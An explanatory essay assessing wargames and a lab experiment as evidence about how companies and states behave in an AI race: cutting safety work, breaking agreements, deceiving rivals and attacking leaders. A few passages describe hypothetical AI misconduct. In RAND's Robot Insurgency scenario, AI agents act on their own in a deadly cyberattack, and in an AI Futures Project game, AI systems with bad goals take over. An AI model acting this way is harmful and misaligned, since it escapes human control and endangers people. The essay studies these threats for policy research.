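# Wargames and Behavioral Experiments as Evidence about AI Race Behavior

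## What the evidence is meant to show, and how wargames and experiments produce it

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states gain by reaching advanced AI before their rivals. Forecasts of such a race depend on guesses about how the competitors would behave, such as whether a company in the lead would delay a dangerous system if a rival were close behind. Because there are few real cases, researchers have looked for evidence in wargames, in which people play the leaders of companies and states, and in laboratory experiments, in which people compete for real money under fixed rules.

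In a recent real case, the AI developer Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a passage reposted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company near the front can choose to wait, but we can still only guess whether it would wait six months or whether its competitors would wait at all.

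The usual race argument is that whoever gets to advanced AI first gains a great deal, safety work takes time, and a developer that slows down alone loses the lead to somebody else. So everyone hurries, including those who would prefer that everyone went slower. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, as did Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September 2026, many people inside the companies were making the argument themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who doubt that they can safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint.

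People who make this argument often cite history. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported. A sceptic can fairly reply that companies sell AI to the public, whereas the bomb was a state secret. Rejecting the comparison removes one reason to expect a rush, but it isn't evidence of restraint, and the premise that people cut corners under this kind of pressure still needs support.

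Incentives alone can't establish that premise either, because people often don't do what pays most. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies for money. The option labelled Unsafe earned more in every round, whatever the rival did, but it added to a risk of losing everything at the end. From the second round on, participants chose it about 58% of the time, and only 64% of the time even in the version of the game where that risk never rose above 10%.

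People are sometimes kinder than self-interest predicts. *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences* (Falk and Heckman, 2009) describes experiments in which one participant plays a firm and makes a binding wage offer, and another plays a worker who accepts it and then chooses how much effort to put in. Effort costs the worker money, and the firm can't punish slacking. A selfish worker would do the minimum, and a firm expecting that would pay the minimum. Yet in many runs of the game, higher wages led to more effort. In contests for a prize, the prediction tends to be wrong in the opposite direction, and people spend more than self-interest would justify. Because the errors run in both directions, we can't safely correct for them without observing how people behave.

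### Five claims about behaviour

The race argument contains at least five claims about what actors do, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

1. Actors overspend to win, putting more into the race than their expected gain would justify.
2. Laggards take more risk: an actor that has fallen behind cuts more safety work than the leader does.
3. Actors copy a rival's unsafe conduct.
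4. Agreements to slow down are rare, or the parties break them.
5. A trailing state may attack the leader, by sabotage or by force, to stop it from using what it has built.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If laggards take more risk than leaders, then a company in front has some room to be careful, and the danger comes mostly from whoever is chasing it. If actors also copy each other's unsafe conduct, the leader has less room, because it starts matching the laggard's risks. The claim about attacks has little to do with safety work. A careful leader could still be attacked, perhaps because pausing for safety gave a frightened rival time to act.

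The word "escalation" has two meanings in this research. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already spent on it, as when a company keeps funding a doomed model after spending a billion dollars on it. Conflict escalation means moving to more hostile or violent acts in a dispute, such as attacks. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) use the word in the conflict sense in *Wargames as Data*, when they ask whether cyberattacks make wars more likely to grow. An experiment in which students keep putting money into a losing investment is relevant to overspending, but it is very weak evidence about whether a government would bomb a data centre.

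### The race as a wargame

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, in a setting where failure does no real harm. A wargame needs human players, some friction that hinders their plans (an opponent, a tight budget, missing information) and results that shape what they face next. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, notes that researchers could also use the method to study subjects other than war, such as natural disasters or economic cooperation.

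A wargame needs a way to decide what happens when players' moves conflict, which is called adjudication. Methods have varied since two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, devised the modern wargame in the 1820s, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Some games use fixed rules, as the board game Risk does. In others, the players agree on a likely outcome or a computer model calculates one. In the "free" version of the Prussian game, which the Naval Postgraduate School dates to after 1870, an umpire listened to both plans and chose a winner based on precedent, experience and argument.

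A tabletop exercise is a short wargame built on discussion, usually lasting hours. A facilitator presents a scenario, the players say what they would do, and the facilitator tells them what happens as a result. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that full-scale wargames can run for more than a week and take a year to prepare. Decision games take only an hour or two. Players answer questions about a scenario, and their answers often don't affect what happens next.

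In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, two or three people would typically play the company from the opening question, which has a lead, a close rival and a possibly dangerous system. Other teams play a competing company and two governments. Each turn, every team divides up its research effort and writes down up to two other actions of its own devising, without knowing what the others have written. The leading company could hold its system back, ask its government for protection, offer the rival a joint safety programme, or try to steal the rival's work. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, and the next turn starts from the result. Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI* that a game takes four to five hours.

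The main advantage of such a game is that players can try any action they think of, so treaties and attacks can happen without the designers having to guess in advance what form they will take. The drawback is that nobody can say with confidence why a game went as it did. If the leader delays and then loses, the cause may be the delay, a theft by the rival, or the facilitator's belief that leaders who delay lose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitators differed somewhat in how they ruled on matters such as the safety of an advanced AI system. Even small differences in procedure matter a lot here, because these rulings determine the consequences of rushing. Tecott complains more generally that adjudicators work fast and out of sight, have their own teaching and research goals, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want.

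### The race as an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a similar situation without a facilitator. They recruited participants online and paired them at random, with each playing one company. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever has gone further wins a prize worth £2, on top of small earnings from each round.

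Only winners, including those who tie, risk a "setback" that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. A player who chose Unsafe in six of ten rounds and won the 60% version would have a 36% chance of losing everything.

The experiment reduces the opening question to a single choice. A participant who is half a step ahead and chooses Safe will lose the lead that round if the rival chooses Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis covers 2,888 such decisions by 338 participants, all made under written rules that another team could reuse. Participants were also paid, which Falk and Heckman argue gives people a reason to take their choices seriously, because a careless one costs them money. But participants could not negotiate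 a pause, inspect each other's work or call in a government. An experiment with two options is good for studying risk-taking by laggards, or copying, but it cannot show whether states attack each other.

### What each method can establish

Internal validity is how well a study shows that one thing caused another within the study. The best way to achieve it is random assignment, in which chance decides who plays under which conditions, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. If more people then choose Unsafe in one group, the difference in conditions is the likely cause.

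An experiment can pay people and fix the rules without assigning participants to conditions at random. Fernández Domingos and Han ran their three risk levels on different dates, with the 10% version last, and about 69% of participants in that version were South African, against 23% in the 60% version. Their main statistical analysis adjusts for nationality, which helps, but the comparison between risk levels is still weaker than it would be with random assignment. Participants also fell behind in the race partly because of their own earlier choices, so the finding that laggards chose Unsafe more often is an association, and the researchers warn against interpreting it as causal.

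Wargames can use random assignment, as experiments do. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano randomly gave each of more than 250 players in a cyber conflict game one of four briefing packets, which varied whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether the players could respond with one. Reddie and colleagues, who describe the game, note that this design gave up a live adversary, so players never faced an opponent who could think. They treat this as one case of a "trilemma" in which designers trade off realism, player engagement and usefulness for analysis. Lacking a live adversary is a serious limitation for studying an AI race, because the rival's reactions are most of what researchers want to observe.

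A second safeguard is pre-registration, which means fixing the hypotheses and tests in writing before seeing the data. Analyses chosen afterwards are exploratory, and because any rich set of data contains patterns that arose by luck, a researcher who goes looking will find some. Pre-registration spread after attempts to repeat published experiments often failed. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) cites one effort in which fewer than 40% of psychology experiments gave a significant result the second time, and another in which about two-thirds of economics experiments did. The distinction matters for the AI race experiment because its pre-registered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general taste for gambling did not predict their choices. The findings about laggards and copying came from exploratory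 analysis.

External validity is how well a result holds for other people, settings and stakes. Wargames are supposed to be stronger here. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend them for studying rare events that leave little evidence to observe. They argue that immersed players, ideally ones with relevant experience, behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do. Tecott accepts that this may make wargames better than surveys but doubts that it makes them good enough. It is a leap to suppose that players who only imagine millions of deaths think as a president facing them would.

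Players can also bring historical analogies into a wargame, which is a problem for anyone using wargames to avoid them. In SIGNAL, a nuclear game that Reddie and colleagues helped to build, players treated the large unlabelled country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. Someone playing China's government in a game about a race may likewise act out what they have read about arms races. The result would then reflect the analogy while appearing to be independent evidence. The laboratory version is also open to this problem, since its instructions told participants that they were competing for "technological supremacy".

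The more realistic method does not necessarily have greater external validity. Falk and Heckman write an outcome as $Y = f(X_1, \ldots, X_N)$, where the $X$s are all of its causes. The effect of changing $X_1$, such as how close the rival is, generally depends on the values of all the others, including the size of the prize and who is playing. A £2 race between strangers measures that effect at one set of values, and a game among AI policy specialists measures it at another. Neither set matches the values in a real AI race. Larger payments do not always change behavior, either. In the wage experiments, workers still repaid generosity when the sums involved equalled three months' income.

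In the trade-off List describes, a study with only internal validity gives a reliable answer to a narrow question, while one with only external validity gives an unreliable answer to a broad one. How far either method supports forecasts is disputed. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that wargames are not predictive and that no two will ever be exactly alike. Tecott thinks this sort of caution understates their value, because anyone who learns what causes a behaviour in a game has learned something about when to expect it elsewhere. That seems right for games that researchers repeat many times while changing one thing, but a single session mostly shows that something could happen.

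## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race

One session of a wargame shows little, but facilitators have run Intelligence Rising dozens of times under roughly the same rules, and its designers have written up what they remember of 43 games. In those games, companies raced, governments reacted late, agreements to slow down were rare and usually broke down, and the losing side sometimes attacked. These outcomes all fit the race argument, but some of them also follow directly from the rules.

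### One turn

In a standard game, the two governments are the United States and China, and the two companies are firms such as Alphabet (which owns Google) and Tencent. The game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describe four to six rounds of about half an hour each. Each round represents two years, according to the *Intelligence Rising* project page of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

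Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. The teams negotiate before they choose their two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. Each team must also assign all of its AI researchers, or "talent", to projects, which it can hide from the other teams.

A middle round might combine these moves, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues give as examples. The US government issues more visas to AI researchers and quietly offers Alphabet money to work on autonomous weapons. China's government invests in chip factories and secretly sends hackers to copy Alphabet's research. Tencent runs a recruitment drive through its video games. Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, and puts most of its talent into basic research.

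The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, often by rolling several six-sided dice and counting each 5 or 6 as a success. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in which a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with one unit succeeds a third of the time, and one with three units about 70% of the time ($1 - (2/3)^3 \approx 0.70$). So a team that poaches a rival's researchers improves its own odds and worsens the rival's.

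Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances have to come before others. It has four levels and two branches, one for language and world modelling and one for systems that learn by trial and error. New technologies unlock products and capabilities, such as automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. New technologies also create "concerns", such as misinformation, which lower a shared stability score unless somebody deals with them. In one example, the score starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

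Two forms of radically transformative AI are at the top of the tree. One is AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals. The other is "comprehensive AI services", a large set of specialised systems that together could do about as much. A team wins by developing either one safely. It can also win by getting one of its four scores three points above the next highest and keeping that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero, or if any team develops radically transformative AI with too little safety work.

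A final dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy in the final round, each rolls separately, and one failure is enough for a bad ending. If the rolls are independent, two teams that each have an 80% chance of success have only a 64% chance of both succeeding. A close finish in this game is therefore more dangerous than a clear win, partly because more teams have to roll.

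### From a three-person role play to a structured game

The game grew out of an exercise that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried with Shahar Avin of CSER in July 2017. By CSER's account, the exercise did not end well. Over the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed a free-form version in which players chose their own roles and the facilitator decided almost everything else. One game's scenario ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars, and an AGI that sources gave a 25% to 75% chance of being safe.

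Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each, by the time they wrote their paper for a February 2020 conference. A five-day workshop in 2019 had produced a structured game for eight players, with the technology tree and the dice. After a second workshop in February 2020, the team built an online version because of the pandemic and added formal conditions for winning and losing.

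The early paper reports that in almost all the structured games, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. It's hard to tell whether this shows a compulsion to race or an effect of the game's design. Under the rules in the later slides, every team must assign all its researchers every turn. It can put them on safety projects but can't leave them idle.

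Avin and colleagues also found that agreements on safety came more easily when players were inclined to cooperate, when they started early, or when they faced a common threat such as a major accident. They had played only a few structured games at that point, and they called these results preliminary.

### How the record of 43 games came about

The larger study appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2025, after a preprint in October 2024. It covers 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Thirty-eight were for existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or other nonprofits, four AI companies and two insurance companies. These games usually had 8 to 12 players. The other five had 20 to 60 players each and took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

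Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated the games. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, describing what happened and ranking eleven themes by prominence, such as espionage and agreements between states. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client.

To gather the three authors' recollections, a fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each of them a document containing their own old forms. The three then separately answered three questions, including which storylines, strategies and behaviours kept recurring. In a joint session they grouped the answers on virtual sticky notes and agreed on labels for the groups.

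This is a sensible way to organise memories, but it can't recover what nobody wrote down. The earliest games were almost four years old by the end of the period. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list a single facilitator for 33 of the 43 games, so most games had no second memory to check against. They publish no counts from the theme rankings. They report that things happened in "most games", "quite a few games" or "a large minority", which readers can't turn into rates.

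### Findings that owe most to the rules

In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could regulate them, as the designers intended. Unless a government acts early, companies race ahead and create problems that states then have to handle.

The two-action limit makes it even harder for governments to catch up. A real government can draft an AI law, fight an election and negotiate with a rival power in the same two years. In the game, a US team that spends one action on getting re-elected has one left for everything else, while research advances every turn without using any actions. The players were also partly responsible, since government teams struggled to think of effective regulation, and some were still busy with misinformation or data governance while a company was pursuing radically transformative AI. But under these rules, governments would probably fall behind even if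 very able people played them.

The designers also made technology advance faster than their own median estimates, so that players would leave thinking progress might be quicker than they had expected. The faster pace also kept the geopolitics familiar, since players didn't have to imagine the world of 2070. By 2024 the fast version had proved more accurate than the designers expected, so the assumption may have been a good one. Still, the facilitators' report that rapid change destabilised the world partly reflects their own choice of speed.

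Every two turns, the facilitator rolls dice for a US election, adjusting for factors such as unrest and the economy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a switch from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and agreements, and tended to end badly. The severity depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching quickly between playing one party's president and the other's.

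Both the rules and the players' choices contributed to broken agreements. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly, and in those that did, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. But facilitators could use an optional "defection check", in which they secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to defect. They also indicated how easy cheating would be, based on the effort put into verification. The players decided whether to cheat, but they didn't have to come up with the idea, plan it or hide it from their own employees. There would probably have been fewer defections without the prompt, though nobody seems to have tested this.

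Negotiators also had to fit two years of diplomacy into part of a half-hour round, so it isn't surprising that the treaties were hasty. Races often led to last-minute talks between the two governments, which usually failed to find terms that both could accept.

### What the players brought

When research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. The victory conditions encourage a race but don't determine who races whom. In most games, states competed through companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. States competed directly in a large minority of games, often nationalising companies to do so.

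The rules present all four teams as separate, but the players representing China's government and the Chinese company typically spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, without anyone telling them to. The US government had to persuade its companies to cooperate. They often wanted favourable regulation in return, and they hid their actions from it much more often than the Chinese company hid its actions from China's government. Most of the players were American or European, so this pattern is better evidence of how Westerners imagine Chinese companies than of how those companies behave. The same caution applies to the facilitators' impression that teams playing China took AI safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States.

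In most games, players deceived each other. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the frontier until all safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. The rules allow secret moves, but the players chose to use them to break promises. Theft was also very common. A team that had led all game could discover in the last round that a rival had copied its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

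Companies spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered and tried to get them to help pay for it, but put most of their own research into reaching the next level. Near the end, they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety work. This supports the claim that competitors cut safety work under pressure. We can't tell from it whether laggards cut more than leaders, because the facilitators did not compare them.

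In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from reaching radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a bloc, such as China and Tencent acting together, and often used hacking. In some games attackers used troops or autonomous weapons, and in a few they used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the ending, since it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

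The facilitators often saw strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict, fearing that the winner would impose its values permanently. They came to think that safety work needs to be paired with an agreement that guarantees the losing side's autonomy. Running the games also made them much more worried about a real war over AI.

The rules may explain some of this. Teams have military and cyber scores they can use, and a losing team in the last round has little reason to hold back, because the game ends before it has to live with the results. A real government would have to live with them, but one that expects permanent subjection may also feel it has little to lose, which is the fear the facilitators describe. So the games show that informed people in these roles will act on a plausible reason for an attack, but we can't tell from them how often real leaders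 would.

### Nobody chose to wait

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all the games, the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay. Many players knew about AI safety before they arrived, and many had argued for it in their roles.

This finding is stronger than the one about defection because players were offered the chance to wait. That offer should, if anything, have led to more waiting, whereas prompting players to cheat probably leads to more cheating. The offer also rules out the explanation that excited players forgot they had the option.

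But the scoring favours deployment, because the victory conditions count a rival's safe success as a defeat. Suppose a team's system has a 60% chance of being safe. If the team waits a turn, suppose there is a 40% chance that it wins later, a 35% chance that a rival wins safely, and a 25% chance of disaster. Deploying now gives the team a better chance of winning (60% rather than 40%), but waiting gives the world a better chance of avoiding disaster (75% rather than 60%). The scoring therefore rewards deployment in cases where a cautious person would wait. This incentive is stronger in the final round, because a team that waits may not get another turn.

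Real companies may well face similar incentives, which would make the rule realistic. But the result is not separate evidence that those incentives exist, because the designers built them into the game.

The claim that no team delayed also covers every game, including the 26 without a form, so a single forgotten exception would make it false. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also don't say how many teams faced the choice. Some games ended before anyone reached radically transformative AI, because one side had gained a decisive lead in cyber power.

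In some games, players decided to pause AI development before reaching AGI or comprehensive AI services, which gave them time to check that the technology was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that such pauses often prevented catastrophe, but call the pauses "perhaps less realistic".

This is compatible with the finding about delay, because the same players could easily agree to pause before AGI and refuse to wait once they have a system ready to deploy. Before AGI, nobody has a winning system, so a team that pauses gives up a chance of winning later. There are also turns left in which to build trust, and the other teams can stop too. Once a team has a system ready, waiting means giving up a prize it could take immediately. It may also have to decide alone, with a rival about to deploy or attack.

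If that's right, people who want companies to be careful should seek commitments before anyone has the system, rather than rely on the winner to be careful afterwards. The games support this only weakly. Players who agreed to pause had probably already been cooperating, and the facilitators decided how much safer the pause made everyone, so the pause itself may not explain the better endings. Researchers could test the idea by offering teams the chance to wait at randomly chosen points, some before the breakthrough and some after.

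### The players and the facilitators

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The players tended to be young, educated and affluent, and from Europe or North America. Twenty-one games were in Britain and seven in the United States, eight were fully remote, and none of the listed locations is in China.

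The players were trying to act as they thought executives would. This makes the absence of delay less alarming than if they had acted on their own views, since people who worry about AI risk might be more cautious than real executives. In the early games, Avin and colleagues noticed that many people had some idea of what a US president cares about, but far fewer knew what the head of a technology company or an AI lab does. A player who doesn't know the job has to rely on a general picture of how companies behave, and may well have taken it from the same writing about AI races that the game is supposed to test. Players' knowledge improved over the years, and four of the games were for AI companies, but the facilitators don't report those games' results separately.

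The facilitators' influence is a bigger problem. The three people who ran the games also helped design them and wrote the study. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they swapped lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent. A facilitator who has seen several games end in war may also find war more plausible and rule accordingly in the next one. The 43 games are therefore much weaker evidence than 43 independent tests would be.

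The game's designers also had reasons other than accuracy for some of their choices, though this doesn't mean that anybody rigged the games. They wanted to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they describe the game as mainly a teaching exercise. CSER lists making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" first among its aims. A dramatic crisis serves that aim better than ten years of patient testing would.

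They also list ways the world has departed from the model. The teams play very large firms, but by 2024 smaller companies were leading much of the innovation, and the game treats those companies as outside shocks. An agreement among four teams is easier to reach than one that must include every serious developer, so this part of the design may make cooperation look too easy.

### Later versions, and a missing study of the players

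In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a set of policies for governing advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with this feature out of their analysis. Comparing games with and without it could have shown whether governments were slow because they lacked ideas or because the rules held them back. Axios reports that newer games may also cast teams as OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

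A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay now manages the game. Open Charities' *Technology Strategy Roleplay* page lists it as registered in November 2022. More than 250 people have played the game, according to *Science 2030* by Brammer, Vora and colleagues. *Science 2030* describes a newer game that Google DeepMind developed with the charity, but that game is about AI's effects on science, so it adds little on racing. A 2026 documentary has the same name as the game in this study, but the British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) page credits the film's wargame to Marc Warner, so the film may show a different game.

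The designers also planned to study the players. In their 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Mani and colleagues, and in the journal version they promise results from surveys and interviews. CSER has also announced publications that draw on surveys from before and after the games. No such study appears to have come out by December 2026. The planned research was mainly about how the game changes people's beliefs, but interviews could also have settled whether the teams that deployed thought a real company would do the same or just wanted to win, which facilitators can't determine from memory.

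## Other AI strategy exercises, from RAND to the AI Futures Project

If the racing in Intelligence Rising came mainly from its rules, exercises with different rules should produce less of it. Other teams have built exercises about AI and national power, but many have only one side. Participants play the US government, hear about a crisis and decide what to tell the president. Nobody plays China, so China can't respond and no race can develop. Such an exercise can still show what might make a government want to race.

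### RAND's committee exercises

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, calls its exercises "Day After AGI" games. Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours a run, that is roughly 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which 10 to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions and then discuss what to recommend. In the second turn,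 the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the players discuss it again. Notetakers record the conversation, and RAND analysts later compare notes from several runs to find out which judgments the recommendations depended on.

The second turn is scripted in advance, so what players recommend in the first turn doesn't change what they face next. Players can also call for more money for AI companies without taking it from anything else, so the exercise can't show whether governments overspend. Neither is a flaw given RAND's purpose, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND wants to know what information, capabilities and plans officials would wish they had.

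### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the RAND scenario most directly relevant to racing. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it, which at the usual group size means 60 to 96 players. In the first turn, players see intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI. Players had to judge whether to believe the company, and they didn't all mean the same thing by AGI.

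They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation to help US companies move faster, and they discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Beyond that, the players disagreed, and Predd and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the players' differing beliefs. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, quick enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players' beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis.

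Players' preferences also depended on how they ranked the dangers. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

So the same intelligence reports led some players towards a race and others towards a deal. This is a problem for versions of the race argument in which the situation alone forces everyone to hurry. A government loses little by being careful and coming second if the first country to reach AGI gains a six-month lead, but coming second is a disaster if the winner gains permanent dominance. The players couldn't agree on which situation they were in.

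The hardest position is to expect the advantage to be permanent and also fear the technology. Someone in that position would value an agreement highly, but a rival who secretly broke it would gain the permanent advantage. I expect them to care more about verification than about the terms.

The evidence that these beliefs drove the recommendations is weaker than it looks. Players voiced their beliefs and recommendations in the same two-hour conversation, so someone who already wanted to race may have adopted first-mover advantage as a justification. RAND could test this by randomly assigning groups to different briefings. Some groups would hear that intelligence agencies expect the winner's lead to last for decades, and others that they expect rivals to catch up within a year.

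The scenario also starts with a rival that has already decided to sprint. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's real approach as mixed, with AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing but not guiding China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power. Players who had been told this first might have been less keen to hurry.

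Real officials have disagreed along similar lines. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration saw losing the lead to China as the bigger danger. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the magazine that winning required safety. But Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI policy, said most people there thought the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was overblown. So officials can be eager to race without expecting a sudden, decisive breakthrough, and Two Moonshots may overstate how much racing depends on that expectation.

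### What one side cannot see

Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how quickly a group's attitude to China can change, though it isn't about a race. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and players don't learn until the second turn that AI agents were responsible. Smith and colleagues report that if China was behind the attack, players saw it as an act of war that called for an assertive response to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks, but they recognised that they could hardly do both. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses.

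A live Chinese team would have had its own theory about the attack and would have been watching what the Americans did. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A committee like RAND's can record that its players chose restraint, but it can't discover whether a rival would misread it. A rival could misread an AI pause in the same way. If a government stopped announcing new systems, its rival might think it had moved its best work into secret.

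The players' backgrounds also varied a lot. Of the 50 people in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One run had only officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts. RAND made small changes to the scenario each time, so the runs weren't exact repeats.

The method has since spread to Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Sytsma (2026), another *Infinite Potential* report, draws on 26 games about economic disruption. Exercises like these may help governments prepare, but they don't test racing,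 so RAND's many runs provide much less evidence about AI races than one might expect from their number.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise in which people play governments, leading AI companies and the AI safety community. Another player plays the AI systems and draws their goals from a range that includes good ones, bad ones and mixtures of the two.

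One participant has described two of these games. In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the participant expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and humanity won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent power. It wanted to avoid both a catastrophe and American dominance of AI, while the other players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to. China couldn't secure a pause, and the AI systems won easily.

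The participant attributes the results to unequal bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so if talks failed it could still win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China had no such fallback and would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal in the first game, even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. In the second game, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't want to stop.

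Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose each government values winning alone at 100, sharing the future under a deal at 60, and losing to a rival or to AI at 0. Suppose also that the United States would beat China nine times out of ten if AI doesn't take over first. If the US government puts the risk of takeover at 10%, racing is worth 81 to it ($0.9 \times 0.9 \times 100$), so it refuses the deal. If it puts the risk at 50%, racing is worth only 45, so it accepts. Racing is worth at most 9 to China in either case, so China always wants the deal.

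In this model, the leader's fear of AI determines whether there is a pause, and the trailing power's fear makes no difference. If this held in reality, persuading the trailing power would achieve little. But because only the leader's fear matters, the outcomes of the two games follow fairly directly from the starting assumptions. In the first game, the American role included leading a pause agreement, so the players didn't have to come up with the idea.

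The model leaves out threats, which could give a laggard some leverage. If China could credibly threaten an attack with a 40% chance of ruining the American project, racing would be worth about 49 to the less worried US government instead of 81, and the deal would look better. One of the organisers thought China could have been bolder in the second game and pushed harder for a deal early on. China had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

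AI Futures Project's own proposal along these lines, *AI 2040*, describes a future in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", with each side able to destroy the other's AI hardware. If that worked, the ability to attack would help hold an agreement together. But it could also start the war it was meant to prevent, and we can't tell from the two games which is more likely.

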